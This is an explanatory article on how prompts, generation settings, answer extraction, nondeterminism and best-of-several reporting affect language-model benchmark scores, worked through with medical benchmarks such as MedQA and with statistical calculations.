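# Reporting language-model benchmark results so that they can be compared: generation settings, best scores, and zero-shot and few-shot results

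## What does a benchmark score leave unsaid?

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. Researchers and companies use benchmarks to compare language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. They usually report accuracy, the share of questions a model answered correctly, and these figures are listed side by side in tables. The comparisons matter in medicine because clinicians have begun to use language models in routine work, as Warner, Grandhi and colleagues (2026) note in *Medmarks*, a suite of 30 medical benchmarks.

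A benchmark score, such as an accuracy of 85%, depends on the test procedure as well as the model. The procedure includes the prompt, the model's settings, the code that finds the answer in the output, and the rule for handling outputs where the code finds none. If two models were tested with different procedures, the difference between their scores may come from the procedures, and readers can't tell whether it does from a table that reports only the scores.

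### Three medical benchmarks

MedQA, MedMCQA and PubMedQA are common benchmarks in the medical literature. *What Disease does this Patient Have?* (Jin, Pan and colleagues, 2020) introduced MedQA, which takes its questions from medical licensing exams and mock tests. Its US part has 1,273 test questions, each with four options in the usual version. MedMCQA (Pal, Umapathi and Sankarasubbu, 2022) has about 193,000 four-option questions from Indian entrance exams for postgraduate medical training. PubMedQA (Jin, Dhingra and colleagues, 2019) gives the model a research question and the abstract of the study that addressed it, without the conclusion. The model must answer yes, no or maybe, and the test set has 500 questions.

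A benchmark's name does not fully specify the test. *Enhancing Retrieval Augmentation via Adversarial Collaboration* (2025) explains that researchers score models on MedMCQA's 4,183 validation questions because the answers to its 6,150 test questions are not public. Pal and colleagues considered the test questions harder. PubMedQA questions normally come with an abstract, as they did in *Large Language Models Encode Clinical Knowledge* (2022), the paper on Google's medical model Med-PaLM. But *SEMA-RAG* (2026) reports scores on a different task, in which the system gets no abstract and has to find the evidence itself, and only an asterisk in the name "PubMedQA\*" marks the difference.

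The number of answer options also affects scores. MedQA's four-option version omits one wrong answer, chosen at random, from each question, which raises the expected score for guessing from 20% to 25%. Medbullets, another set of medical exam questions, has both four-option and five-option versions. Warner and colleagues found that the extra wrong answer, together with a reshuffled order, could lower accuracy considerably, mostly in smaller models.

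### From question to score

One MedQA question describes a 27-year-old man who has had painful urination for three days and recently had unprotected sex on a trip. His urine contains white blood cells, but the culture is negative. The options for the most likely cause are (A) Chlamydia trachomatis, which is correct, (B) systemic lupus erythematosus, (C) Mycobacterium tuberculosis and (D) Treponema pallidum.

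The evaluator first puts this question into a template, the fixed text that surrounds every question in the benchmark. A common template lists the options with their letters and asks for a letter. The "cloze" template omits the list, and the evaluator checks which answer text the model assigns the highest probability as a continuation. Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models*, tried both on ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions. Mistral-7B scored 50.1% with the cloze template and 72.4% with lettered options, while Llama-2-7B scored 43.5% and 42.8% respectively. Mistral-7B therefore leads by 6.6 points with the cloze template and by 29.6 points with lettered options.

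The template may also include solved examples, each a question with its correct answer, before the question being scored. A zero-shot prompt contains the task and no solved examples, while a few-shot, or k-shot, prompt contains k of them. Few-shot prompts date from models that could only continue text and needed a pattern to follow. According to Lambert's 2026 lecture *The Evolution of Frontier Model Evaluation*, five examples were standard for MMLU, a broad exam benchmark with 57 subjects, and zero-shot prompts had become the norm by early 2025. The label "5-shot" doesn't specify which five examples the prompt contained or their order. In *Inference for Reasoning Models*, Verma (2026) gave the model Qwen3-8B the same five examples in five different orders and measured MMLU accuracies from 35.8% to 69.8%. A test of one model and five orders is poor evidence of the usual size of the effect,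 but it does show that order can matter a great deal.

The evaluator also decides whether the model should reason before it answers. In chain-of-thought prompting, the model writes out intermediate steps first. It might write that the white cells suggest an infection and that the negative culture makes the usual bacteria less likely, and continue until it reaches a lettered answer. Many recent models do this without being asked.

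Next the model generates its output one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. For each new token, it calculates how likely every entry in its vocabulary is to come next. The software then picks one and adds it to the text. Settings such as temperature control how the software picks. Some evaluators sample many complete answers and score the most frequent one, a method called self-consistency. Output length is also limited, and a question normally counts as wrong if the model reaches the limit before giving its answer. On GSM8K, a benchmark of school mathematics problems, Verma measured 51.55% for Qwen3-8B with a limit of 256 tokens and 93.18% with 1,024. Even a limit of 32,000 tokens can be too low for some answers. In *Medmarks*, one reasoning model reached that limit in 13% of its answers.

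Some evaluations generate nothing at all. The evaluator takes the prompt $x$ and each candidate answer $y$, made up of tokens $y_0, \dots, y_{m-1}$, and adds up the log-probabilities that the model assigns to those tokens:

$$\log P(y \mid x) = \sum_{i=0}^{m-1} \log p(y_i \mid x, y_0, \dots, y_{i-1})$$

The candidate answer with the highest total log-probability counts as the model's answer. Each token's log-probability is zero or less, so longer answers tend to get lower totals. Some evaluators correct for this by dividing the total by the answer's length in tokens or bytes, while others use the raw total. Biderman and colleagues point out that papers often omit such details. The method can also fail completely. When Verma ran Qwen3-14B on MMLU, three workable combinations of template and scoring method gave scores between 75.2% and 77.2%. A fourth gave 21.1%, which is below chance, because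 the code read the probabilities at a position where the answer letter did not reliably appear.

If the model did generate text, a script must extract the answer from it. A script that searches only for a letter will miss the answer in a sound paragraph that ends with "Chlamydia trachomatis" but never mentions the letter A. In early experiments, Warner and colleagues found that correct answers got no credit because of their format. Small models and medically fine-tuned models ignored the formatting instructions more often than others, so a strict script would have biased the comparison against them. The final script accepts the letter, the exact answer text, or both. The extraction rule can change scores substantially even when the answers are plain numbers. Verma scored the same set of GSM8K outputs with three extraction rules and got 90.37%, 87.87% and 54.59%.

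Some outputs contain no readable answer under any rule, and evaluators score these in different ways. Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs its own benchmark tests, gives them zero points, so a few older models scored about 15% on a four-option test where guessing yields 25%. *ABCD* (2026) substitutes a random answer. *Do LLMs Overthink Basic Math Reasoning?* (2025) drops them from the calculation. If a model got 800 of 1,000 four-option questions right and 150 wrong, and gave unreadable answers to the other 50, it would score 80% under the first policy, about 81% under the second and 84% under the third. The effect is smaller for most models, because unreadable answers tend to make up one or two percent of the total.

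Finally, readers can't tell from a score alone how it was averaged. It may come from a single run, which is one complete pass of a model through a benchmark under fixed settings, or it may be the mean of several runs. Epoch AI runs most models 16 times on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. For a benchmark divided into subjects, such as MMLU, the evaluator can average over all questions, or average within each subject and then across subjects. Biderman and colleagues put the difference between these two methods at several percentage points.

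### How precise is one score?

Suppose that everything above is known and fixed. The score still depends on which questions happen to be in the test. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats them as a random draw from a much larger pool of similar questions. The standard error is then the typical distance between the measured accuracy and the accuracy over the whole pool. For an accuracy $p$ on $n$ questions, each right or wrong, it is

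$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

For MedQA, which has 1,273 questions, a score of 85% has a standard error of $\sqrt{0.85 \times 0.15 / 1273} \approx 0.010$, or 1 percentage point. The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the score, from about 83% to 87%. For a score of 77% on a test of 198 questions, the standard error is $\sqrt{0.77 \times 0.23 / 198} \approx 0.030$, or 3 points, and the interval is about 71% to 83%. Miller recommends reporting the number of questions and putting the standard error in parentheses with each score.

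Few tables report the statistical uncertainty of their scores, and the omission affects rankings. *evalci* (2026), which presents a software library for estimating this uncertainty, re-analysed a public comparison of many models and found that a third of the gaps between neighbours in the ranking were not statistically significant after a correction for the number of comparisons.

The standard error formula is valid only if the questions are independent. Where several questions share one passage of text, Miller found that the true standard error could be three times what the formula gives. More important here, the formula covers only the variation that comes from which questions were chosen and, if the model samples its answers, from how those samples fell. It doesn't cover changes to the template or extraction script, which can move the score by far more.

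### Three faults in one table

The following table is invented, and so are its models. Published tables usually have only the first two columns.

| Model | MedQA accuracy | What the reader does not learn |
|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | How the model generated its answers: one per question, or a vote among many |
| B | 87% | That this is the highest of five results for the model |
| C | 84% | That C answered zero-shot, while A and B had five solved examples |

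The printed ranking could depend on differences in procedure, even though sampling error alone is unlikely to explain it. The standard error is about 1 point for each score and about 1.3 or 1.4 for the difference between two scores, while the gaps are 3 points wide. But suppose that A's score came from a vote and a single answer per question would have earned 86%, that B's five results average 84%, and that C would have reached 87% with five examples. The order would then be C, A, B. Other equally reasonable guesses leave the printed order intact. The first two columns don't help a reader choose between these guesses, and neither would more test questions, because the missing facts concern the procedure.

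Anthropic reported 65% accuracy on GPQA Diamond for the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Epoch AI measured a mean of 55% for the same model over 16 runs, with a standard error of 3 points. Epoch AI attributes the gap to different evaluation settings but could not identify which ones, because people who run benchmarks often do not report their prompt and temperature.

### Reproducible and comparable

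Reproducibility and comparability are easy to confuse. A score is reproducible if repeating the same procedure gives the same number, apart from random variation between runs. Two scores are comparable if any difference between them is due only to the models.

Reproducibility and comparability do not guarantee each other. Suppose one laboratory publishes all its code for a five-shot test with a vote among 30 answers, and another publishes all its code for a zero-shot test with a single answer. Anyone can reproduce both scores, but the gap between them still mixes differences in method with differences between the models. If a hospital instead tests six models with one private script, its scores may be comparable with one another, but no outsider can reproduce them. In *HealthContradict*, Zhang, Bornet and colleagues (2026) came close to achieving both. They ran six open models on MedQA, MedMCQA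 and PubMedQA with one public software package and stated which questions they used. The general model Qwen2.5-7B scored 64.49% on MedQA, and a medical model derived from it scored 61.82%. Readers can at least rule out a change of scoring code as the reason for the difference.

Disclosing how a model was tested is easier than comparing models fairly. *A Systematic Survey and Critical Review on Evaluating Large Language Models* (Laskar, Alqahtani and colleagues, 2024) reprints figures that Balloccu and colleagues compiled from 212 papers in a review centred on ChatGPT. About 91% of the papers made their prompts available and 53% their code, but Balloccu and colleagues judged 79% of the comparisons unfair.

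## How much can unreported generation settings change a score?

Generation settings control how a model produces its answer. They include temperature, top-p, the output limit, reasoning effort and the random seed. A generation strategy consists of these settings and any procedure that combines several outputs into one answer. Changing the strategy can move a score by less than one point or by more than 25, depending on the setting, the model and the test.

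### How the software picks a token

At each step, a language model computes a number for every token in its vocabulary, the token's logit. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. Temperature, written $T$, divides the logits before the softmax. If the vocabulary has $N$ tokens with logits $y_1, \dots, y_N$, the probability of token $i$ is

$$p_i = \frac{e^{y_i/T}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} e^{y_j/T}}$$

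Suppose that a model is about to write its answer letter and that only three tokens have a realistic chance:

| Token | Logit | Probability at $T = 1$ | Probability at $T = 0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 66.5% | 86.7% |
| B | 1 | 24.5% | 11.7% |
| C | 0 | 9.0% | 1.6% |

A lower temperature favours the top-ranked token whether or not it is correct. Here, it raises the chance of a correct output from about 67% to 87% if the top-ranked token, A, is the correct answer, but halves the chance of a correct output if the answer is B.

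Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token. Sampling approaches greedy decoding as $T$ approaches zero. The formula divides by $T$, so software usually switches to greedy decoding when the user sets the temperature to 0. At any higher temperature, the software draws tokens at random, so a different random seed (the starting value for the random numbers) can give a different answer from the same probabilities.

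Some settings remove unlikely tokens before the draw. Top-k sampling keeps the $k$ most probable tokens. Top-p sampling keeps the smallest set of top-ranked tokens whose probabilities add up to at least $p$. With top-p at 0.8, the software in the example keeps A and B at $T = 1$, because A alone has only 66.5%. At $T = 0.5$ it keeps only A, which is the same as greedy decoding. Readers therefore need the temperature to interpret a top-p value.

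Reporting both temperature and top-p may still not fully specify how text was generated, because programs apply them in different orders. La Rosa notes in *Temperature Fragility and the Conditional Benefits of Truncation Sampling* (2026) that llama.cpp, a program for running open models, applies top-p before temperature by default. In the example, it would therefore keep both A and B at $T = 0.5$. La Rosa tried both orders on seven models at temperatures of 0.7 and 1.0, and switching the order changed accuracy by at most 4 points.

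Beam search compares whole sequences instead of single tokens. Suppose the first word of a diagnosis is "viral" with probability 0.6 or "bacterial" with probability 0.4. The best continuation of "viral" has a probability of 0.5, so the full diagnosis has a probability of 0.30. The best continuation of "bacterial" has a probability of 0.9, which makes that diagnosis more probable, at 0.36. Greedy decoding misses it because it picks "viral" as the first word. Beam search with a width of two keeps both first words and finds it.

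Reporting that a test used "default settings" does not identify the settings, because defaults vary. According to La Rosa, the default temperature is 0.6 in the configuration file of Llama-3.1-8B, 0.8 in llama.cpp, and 1.0 in the interfaces of OpenAI and Anthropic, while Mistral suggests 0.15 for its instruction-tuned models. Evaluation software adds its own defaults. Epoch AI found default temperatures of 0.0, 0.5, 0.5 and 1.0 in four public code libraries that run GPQA Diamond.

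### Output limits and reasoning effort

Current reasoning models write a long chain of reasoning before they answer, and the amount of reasoning tends to affect their scores more than temperature does. Some don't let users set the temperature, and *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (2025) points out that GPT-5 is one of them. Evaluators control the reasoning with an on/off switch or a reasoning-effort setting with levels such as low, medium and high. They also set the output limit.

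*HealMed* (2026), a medical benchmark in nine languages, reports scores for the open model Qwen3-32B with its "thinking" mode on and off. On 75 English MedQA questions, the model scored 89.33% with thinking (67 correct) and 62.67% without (47 correct). Sampling error can't plausibly explain a gap of 20 questions. Qwen3-32B beat all four of the other general-purpose open models in the comparison with thinking on, but finished behind all four with it off. *HealMed* lists the two modes as separate models, so readers can see a difference that they would miss if the table had only one row for "Qwen3-32B".

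Output limits can have effects at least as large, as Verma found with Qwen3-8B on GSM8K. A limit can also be long enough for some models but too short for others that write more, so the score partly measures how briefly a model writes. La Rosa allowed 1,024 tokens per answer on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with ten options. At a temperature of 0.7, OLMo-3-7B reached the limit in 47% of its answers and Qwen3.5-9B in 29%.

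*A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025) lists the settings that developers of open reasoning models had used on AIME'24, a mathematics test with 30 questions. The limits on output length ran from 3,000 to 32,768 tokens, the temperatures from 0 to 0.7, and the number of answers per question from 1 to 64. Some of the low limits were unavoidable because certain older base models can't handle long texts. When Hochlehnert and colleagues lowered the limit for three models that can handle long texts, accuracy fell.

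The evaluator may also request one setting and get another. Epoch AI found that gpt-oss-120B, an open model from OpenAI, needs more than 32,000 tokens for a proper test on GPQA Diamond, but several companies that host the model impose lower limits. The reasoning-effort setting was also lost between OpenRouter, a service that forwards requests to many hosts, and one of those hosts, Amazon Bedrock, so the model performed the same at all three effort levels. An evaluator could have reported "high effort" without knowing that the setting had not been applied.

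### One answer, a vote, or any of several

The rule for combining outputs can change a score more than any single setting. Suppose that a model answers each two-option question correctly 60% of the time and that its attempts are independent. With one sample per question, the expected score is 60%. Under self-consistency with five samples, the evaluator scores the majority answer, and the expected score is the chance that at least three of the five are right:

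$$\sum_{j=3}^{5} \binom{5}{j}\, 0.6^{\,j}\, 0.4^{\,5-j} \approx 0.68$$

Under any-of-k scoring, or pass@k, a question counts as solved if any of the $k$ samples is right. With five samples, the expected score is $1 - 0.4^5 \approx 0.99$. The same model therefore scores 60%, 68% or 99%, depending on the scoring rule. Coin flips would score about 97% under any-of-five scoring.

Any-of-k scoring makes sense when there is a way to identify the correct attempt. For example, a programmer can run automatic tests on five candidate programs. A clinician who receives five different diagnoses has no such check.

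Readers can't convert a voted score back into a single-answer score, because the effect of voting depends on how a model's errors are spread across questions. Suppose the model has a 90% chance of answering correctly on half of the questions and a 30% chance on the other half. The expected single-answer score is still 60%, but a majority vote of five now lowers it to about 58%, while the any-of-five score would be about 92%. Voting raises the score on questions the model usually gets right and lowers it on two-option questions the model usually gets wrong.

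The best temperature also depends on the scoring rule. Extra samples are only useful if they differ, and a higher temperature makes them more varied but individually less reliable. *One Temperature to Rule Them All?* (2026) examined any-of-k scoring across several models and datasets. Mixing temperatures across samples usually improved scores only modestly over a single temperature tuned to the number of samples. A temperature chosen for one sample may therefore be a poor choice for 64.

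A note such as "64 samples" is also ambiguous, because it doesn't specify how the answers were turned into a score. DeepSeek-R1's score on AIME'24 is the average accuracy of 64 answers per question. Averaging estimates the single-answer score more precisely without inflating it. Taking a vote among the same 64 answers could give a very different number, and counting a question as correct if any of the 64 answers is right would give a much higher one.

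### How far does temperature move accuracy?

For large models, changing the temperature between 0 and 1 usually has little effect on the score. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026) compared temperatures of 0 and 1 on 1,094 factual questions and held everything else fixed. The scores of the four open models, with 31 to 120 billion parameters, changed by less than 1 point, and their ranking stayed the same. In *Two Truths and A Lie?* (2026), GPT-5.4 judged the quality of engineering requirements at five temperatures from 0 to 1, and its median accuracy stayed between 64% and 66%.

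Results on clinical questions are similar, with one exception. Testoni and Calixto (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, gave ten open models 1,810 multiple-choice questions from medical specialties. Raising the temperature from 0.6 to 1.0 hardly changed the models' ranking, but the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-70B lost accuracy, for reasons they did not establish.

Roig (2026), in *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?*, ran a much larger experiment, in which 35 open models answered questions about documents in the prompt. Each model ran eight times at each of four temperatures between 0 and 1. For six models, Roig reports the gap in score between the best and worst temperatures, which ranged from 1.3 to 3.6 points. A temperature of 0 gave the highest accuracy in about 60% of cases. It also made endless repetition more common, in the worst case 48 times as common as at a temperature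 of 1, so greedy decoding (temperature 0) is not always the safer choice.

When Epoch AI varied the prompt and temperature for gpt-oss on GPQA Diamond, with high reasoning effort, average scores ranged from 74% to 80%. The differences were not statistically significant on 198 questions, and Epoch AI saw variation of the same size when it repeated one setup. The settings could still have an effect, since a true difference of 2 or 3 points would be hard to detect on a test this small. But readers should not conclude much from a 6-point gap on GPQA Diamond, whatever its cause.

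Small models are another matter. Pinhanez, Cavalin and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs*, ran models with 2 to 8 billion parameters on the five-option version of MedQA, ten times at each of three temperatures. These are four of their mean accuracies:

| Model | $T = 0.3$ | $T = 0.7$ | $T = 1.0$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| medllama3-v20 (medical) | 73.6% | 73.3% | 73.0% |
| Bio-Medical-Llama-3-8B (medical) | 71.7% | 70.1% | 69.1% |
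| Granite 3.1 8B Instruct (general) | 43.3% | 40.5% | 36.8% |
| BioMistral-7B (medical) | 37.1% | 32.9% | 32.7% |

At a temperature of 0.3, Granite leads BioMistral by about 6 points. A table that listed BioMistral's score at 0.3 and Granite's at 1.0 would make the two models look equal. Chance explains little of this difference, because the standard deviation between runs at one temperature was only 0.2 to 1.5 points. On MMLU-Redux, a corrected version of MMLU, the same group found that Llama-3.3-70B scored 80.5% at all three temperatures, while the untuned base model Llama-3-8B fell from 59.0% to 42.8%. In most of these tests the models had only three tokens for an answer letter, so the results don't show how temperature affects models that reason before answering.

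La Rosa's experiment covers models that do reason first. It tested 13 open models with up to 12 billion parameters on 50 questions from each of two benchmarks. When the temperature rose from 0.7 to 1.3, six models lost 17 to 38 points on MMLU-Pro, and the other seven lost at most 10. The six lost points because more of their responses ran to the token limit or never stated an answer, not because they gave more wrong answers. Llama-3.1-8B lost 38 points, while Hermes-3, which another developer trained from the same base model, lost 19, so neither size nor family predicts the loss well.

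Most of that loss in accuracy occurs at temperatures above the usual defaults. Llama-3.1-8B had lost about 8 points by a temperature of 1.0. Top-p and similar filters also prevent much of the loss. At 1.3, the best filter brought each fragile model back to within 6 points of its accuracy at 0.7. At 0.7 and 1.0, the filters did not reliably improve the models that had kept their accuracy. Omitting the top-p value from a report therefore matters most when the temperature is high.

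How much the seed changes a score depends on the size of the test as well as the size of the model. Hochlehnert and colleagues ran nine reasoning models with about 1.5 or 7 billion parameters on three mathematics tests, with 20 random seeds each. On AIME'24, where one question is worth 3.3 points, changing only the seed moved scores by up to 15 points. The paper calls this a standard deviation, but no standard deviation for AIME'24 in its results table exceeds 9 points, so it is more plausibly the gap between the highest and lowest run. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B averaged 28.7% on AIME'24, with a standard deviation of 4.8 points. On MATH500, which has 500 questions, it averaged 84.9% with a standard deviation of 0.3 points, although that result comes from only three seeds.

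Varying temperature from 0 to 1 changed accuracy by up to 15 points, even after averaging over seeds, and higher temperatures generally gave higher peak scores. Varying top-p changed accuracy by up to 8 points. With a standard deviation of 4.8 points across seeds, an average over ten seeds has a standard error of about 1.5 points, so chance accounts for part of the 15-point change but probably not most of it.

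Some published gains disappeared when models were tested under equal conditions. The three Open-RS models, retrained from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B, were reported to gain 10 to 15 points on several tests. Hochlehnert and colleagues measured them at 28.9%, 31.3% and 29.7% on AIME'24, compared with 28.7% for the original model, and none of the differences was significant.

When a report omits a temperature between 0 and 1, a large model's score on a multiple-choice test with a thousand or more questions is usually uncertain by a point or two. The uncertainty can reach 5 points or more for a model with 8 billion parameters or fewer, and on a test with 30 questions it can be as large as the gap between competing models.

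### Longer medical answers

Multiple-choice tests reduce each output to a letter, which hides many differences in wording that longer answers expose. *A Comparative Study of Decoding Strategies in Medical Text Generation* (Presacan, Nik and colleagues, 2025) compares 11 decoding strategies on five medical tasks: translation, summarisation, question answering, dialogue and image captioning. It uses open models with up to 14 billion parameters and scores most outputs by their similarity to a reference text.

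The effect of the decoding strategy depended on the task. In question answering, the medical model MedAlpaca-7B had a ROUGE score of 0.420 with beam search, 0.384 with greedy decoding and 0.314 with top-k sampling. ROUGE measures how many words and phrases an answer shares with the reference, on a scale from 0 to 1. In translation, Qwen3-14B scored between 0.429 and 0.443 on BLEU, a similar measure. Across all tasks, beam search had the best average rank, but deterministic strategies beat random-sampling ones by a median of only 0.003 ROUGE.

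The study's design limits what we can conclude from these results. Each task had only 100 samples, and no pair of strategies differed significantly within any single task. Presacan and colleagues tried several hyperparameter values for most strategies and kept the best, so a strategy with six candidate values had more chances to score well than greedy decoding, which has none to tune. They also fixed the temperature at 1 for top-k, top-p and the other filters, although many systems combine these with a lower temperature. ROUGE measures shared wording, so an answer with the wrong dose can score well.

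The medical models' scores varied more between strategies than the general models' scores did, and the difference was statistically significant. This finding rests on only five combinations of a medical model and a task. If it holds more widely, an unreported strategy would add more uncertainty to a medical model's score than to a general model's score in the same table.

### The same settings, different answers

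A temperature of 0 and a fixed seed should in theory produce the same output every time. Atil, Aykent and colleagues (2024), in *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings*, tested this on five models, including GPT-4o and Llama-3-70B. They ran each model ten times with identical inputs on eight tasks of 100 to 282 questions each. The best and worst runs differed by 5 to 15 points on some tasks, while the models were nearly stable on others.

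Their abstract also mentions a gap of up to 70% between "best possible" and "worst possible" performance. The best possible score counts a question as correct if any of the ten runs got it right, and the worst possible score counts it only if all ten did. For Mixtral-8x7B on college mathematics, these scores were 75% and 3%, while the median run scored 31.5%. The gap is between two ways of scoring the same ten runs, so no single run need have come near either score.

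Some of the variation comes from the systems that run the models. When Atil and colleagues ran Llama-3-8B on their own hardware without speed optimisations, the results were the same every time. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) describes how hosted services process many users' requests together in batches and split the calculations across processors. This can change the order in which numbers are added, and because computers round the result of each step, a different order can change the last digits of a sum. The difference rarely matters, but if two tokens have almost the same probability, it can change which one greedy decoding picks, and all the later text builds on that token.

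*Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) measured how much accuracy varied under greedy decoding across 12 combinations of processor type, number of processors and batch size. The accuracy of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on AIME'24 had a standard deviation of up to 9 points with 16-bit numbers in the common BF16 format, and almost none with 32-bit numbers. Reasoning models are more affected because near-ties between candidate tokens are common in their output.

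The measured effect of hardware varies with the test. Hochlehnert and colleagues repeated one setup on five computer clusters and saw differences of up to 8 points on AIME'24. Roig ran eight models on NVIDIA and AMD processors, and accuracy differed by less than 1 point for seven of them. The eighth, DeepSeek V3.1, differed by 2 to 3 points, which Roig suspects came from different software versions. The two studies differ partly because three questions on AIME'24 are worth 10 points.

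*Dating the Model* (2026) points out that users of a hosted model often cannot control the batch size, number format or processor type, and that papers rarely report them. It also tests a less obvious cause of variation, the current date in the system prompt (the hidden instructions that precede the user's text). With the date fixed, the model returned identical outputs in every run.

Current hosted models' scores still vary between runs, by an amount that depends on what is being measured. In *Two Truths and A Lie?*, the share of faulty requirements that GPT-5.4 missed ranged from 50% to 80% between runs at a temperature of 0. In *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases*, GPT-5 wrote test cases for software specifications, and its success rate stayed close to 96% in three runs.

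The choice of hosting company can change a score more than rounding does. Epoch AI ran several open models on GPQA Diamond through different hosts, four times each, and kept the other settings constant. Scores differed between hosts for every model. Some hosts returned empty or truncated answers, and some enforced a lower token limit than they advertised. The problems were worse for newer models than for established ones. Epoch AI counted an answer as wrong if the request still failed after three retries, which is harsher than its usual practice and makes the gaps larger than they would be in a careful evaluation. But an evaluator who doesn't look for such faults would publish a score that includes their effect.

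### Do developers' own scores hold up?

Epoch AI compared published GPQA Diamond scores with its own measurements for eight leading models released between 2023 and 2025, one from each developer. None of the differences was statistically significant. If unreported settings regularly distorted scores, independent tests should often disagree with the developers' figures. The largest difference was 2.8 points, for Llama 4 Maverick. GPT-5's published score was 85.7%, and Epoch AI measured 84.5%. Epoch AI also found no sign that developers had inflated their scores with majority votes.

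This is good evidence against large, routine inflation on a well-known test. It is weaker evidence about smaller effects, because Epoch AI's standard errors were 2 to 3 points, so a real difference of that size would have gone unnoticed. It also does not cover less prominent developers or medical benchmarks. The 10-point gap for Claude 3.5 Sonnet shows that larger disagreements occur even for a leading developer on the same test.

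### What a careful settings table can't contain

The HealMed team published a table of its generation settings. The models answered zero-shot and gave one response per question, with a limit of 32 tokens for multiple-choice questions and 2,048 for open ones. The team set the temperature to 0.7 for every model whose interface accepted one and sent no temperature for the others. It left top-p and top-k at the model's or provider's defaults and set no random seed.

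Each entry is clear about what the team did, but several leave the actual value unknown. A reader can't tell which top-p value applied to GPT-5.4 or Claude Opus 4.8, or whether the two were the same. The team may not have known either, since providers don't have to disclose their defaults and can change them. The table also has no entry for reasoning effort, although some of the models, such as o4-mini, are reasoning models. Finally, the table doesn't show whether the limit of 32 tokens, which is far too few for a chain of reasoning, applied to Qwen3-32B's reasoning in thinking mode or only to its final answer.

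The unknown values matter more in some rows than in others. For the large proprietary models, an unknown temperature or top-p probably matters less than the small number of questions. With 75 MedQA questions per language, a score of 90% has a standard error of about 3.5 points. The defaults could matter more for MediPhi, a medical model with 3.8 billion parameters, because changing the temperature greatly changed the scores of some models of similar size in tests by Pinhanez and colleagues. An unknown reasoning effort could matter more than either the sampling settings or the number of questions, since Qwen3-32B's scores in its two modes differ by 27 points.

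## What is wrong with reporting only the best score?

Reporting only the best score means giving the highest of several results without giving the others or saying how many there were. This is misleading even if the report states every generation setting, because the highest result tends to be a lucky one. How much luck raised the score depends on the set of results the developer or the reader chose from.

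### Best of what?

| Best of several... | What differs between them | Can the higher score be a real gain? |
|---|---|---|
| runs | Only chance, such as the random seed | No, because the model and the procedure are the same |
| prompts or strategies | The instructions, examples, settings or voting rule | Partly, because some prompts work better than others |
| model variants | The model itself, for example its fine-tuning | Partly, because some variants are better than others |
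| leaderboard entries | Models from different developers | Partly, but the top entry has probably been lucky too |

These selections can add up. A developer might try five prompts on each of four variants, run the best combination three times and publish the highest result. The leaderboard then puts the highest of all the published results at the top. Even if nobody hides anything, this last step causes a bias whenever a reader takes the top score at face value.

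### How much does luck add?

Suppose that a model's score varies between runs around a mean $\mu$ with a standard deviation $s$, and that the variation follows a normal distribution. Let $\Phi(z)$ be the probability that one run scores below $\mu + sz$. The best of $k$ independent runs is below that value only if all $k$ runs are, which has a probability of $\Phi(z)^k$. The expected best score is therefore

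$$E[\max] = \mu + s\,d_k, \qquad d_k = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} z\,k\,\varphi(z)\,\Phi(z)^{k-1}\,dz$$

where $\varphi$ is the density of the normal distribution. The factor $d_k$ depends only on the number of runs:

| Runs ($k$) | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 | 27 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $d_k$ | 0 | 0.56 | 1.16 | 1.54 | 2.00 | 2.25 |

The first few runs add the most. Five runs already give three quarters of the inflation that ten do.

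Two developers might test identical models with a mean accuracy of 85% and a standard deviation of 1 point between runs. One runs the model ten times and reports the best score, which will be about 86.5%. The other runs it once and reports that score, which will be about 85%. On average, the identical models will appear to differ by about 1.5 points. The first developer will also report the higher score 10 times out of 11, because each of the eleven runs is equally likely to be the highest and ten of them are the first developer's.

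Adding runs makes the mean more accurate but makes the maximum more biased. The mean of the ten runs would have had no bias and a standard error of only 0.3 points. The best of ten can look reliable because, if the developer repeated all ten runs, the new best score would usually be within a point of the old one, but it would also be too high.

The inflation is larger when a model's scores on a test vary more between runs. In the experiments by Pinhanez and colleagues, small models' MedQA scores had standard deviations of 0.2 to 1.5 points between runs, so the best of ten runs would exceed the mean by 0.3 to 2.3 points. On AIME'24, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B had a standard deviation of 4.8 points, so the best of ten runs would exceed the mean by about 7 points.

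A score's uncertainty comes from both variation between runs and the choice of questions, and repeating runs reduces only the first. Zhou and Wen (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, measured both for 16 models on 99 programming problems, with two prompts and five runs each. For the median model, even unlimited repetition would reduce the variance of the score by a factor of only 1.34. Variation between runs therefore made up about a quarter of the variance, so the standard deviation between runs was about half the standard error. If the same were true of MedQA, a score with a standard error of 1 point would have a standard deviation of about 0.5 points between runs, and reporting the best of ten runs would add about 0.8 points. This is a rough estimate, because the factor comes from a single programming benchmark at one temperature and ranged from 1.05 to 1.71 across models.

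### Why do similar tries inflate the score less?

The calculation above assumes independent tries. If the scores of any two tries have a correlation of $\rho$, each score contains some luck that all the tries share and some of its own. Shared luck raises or lowers all the tries together, so picking the highest gains nothing from it. Only the separate luck matters, and its standard deviation is $s\sqrt{1-\rho}$:

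$$E[\max] = \mu + s\sqrt{1-\rho}\;d_k$$

A correlation of 0.75 halves the inflation, and a correlation of 1 removes it.

Variants of one model fail many of the same questions, so if a test happens to contain few of those questions, all the variants benefit. In *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, Yang and Chen (2026) estimated correlations between the scores of related models in 12 families on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open models, and found a typical value of about 0.7. At that correlation, the best score among ten equally good variants would exceed their mean by about 0.8 standard errors, compared with 1.5 if the scores were uncorrelated.

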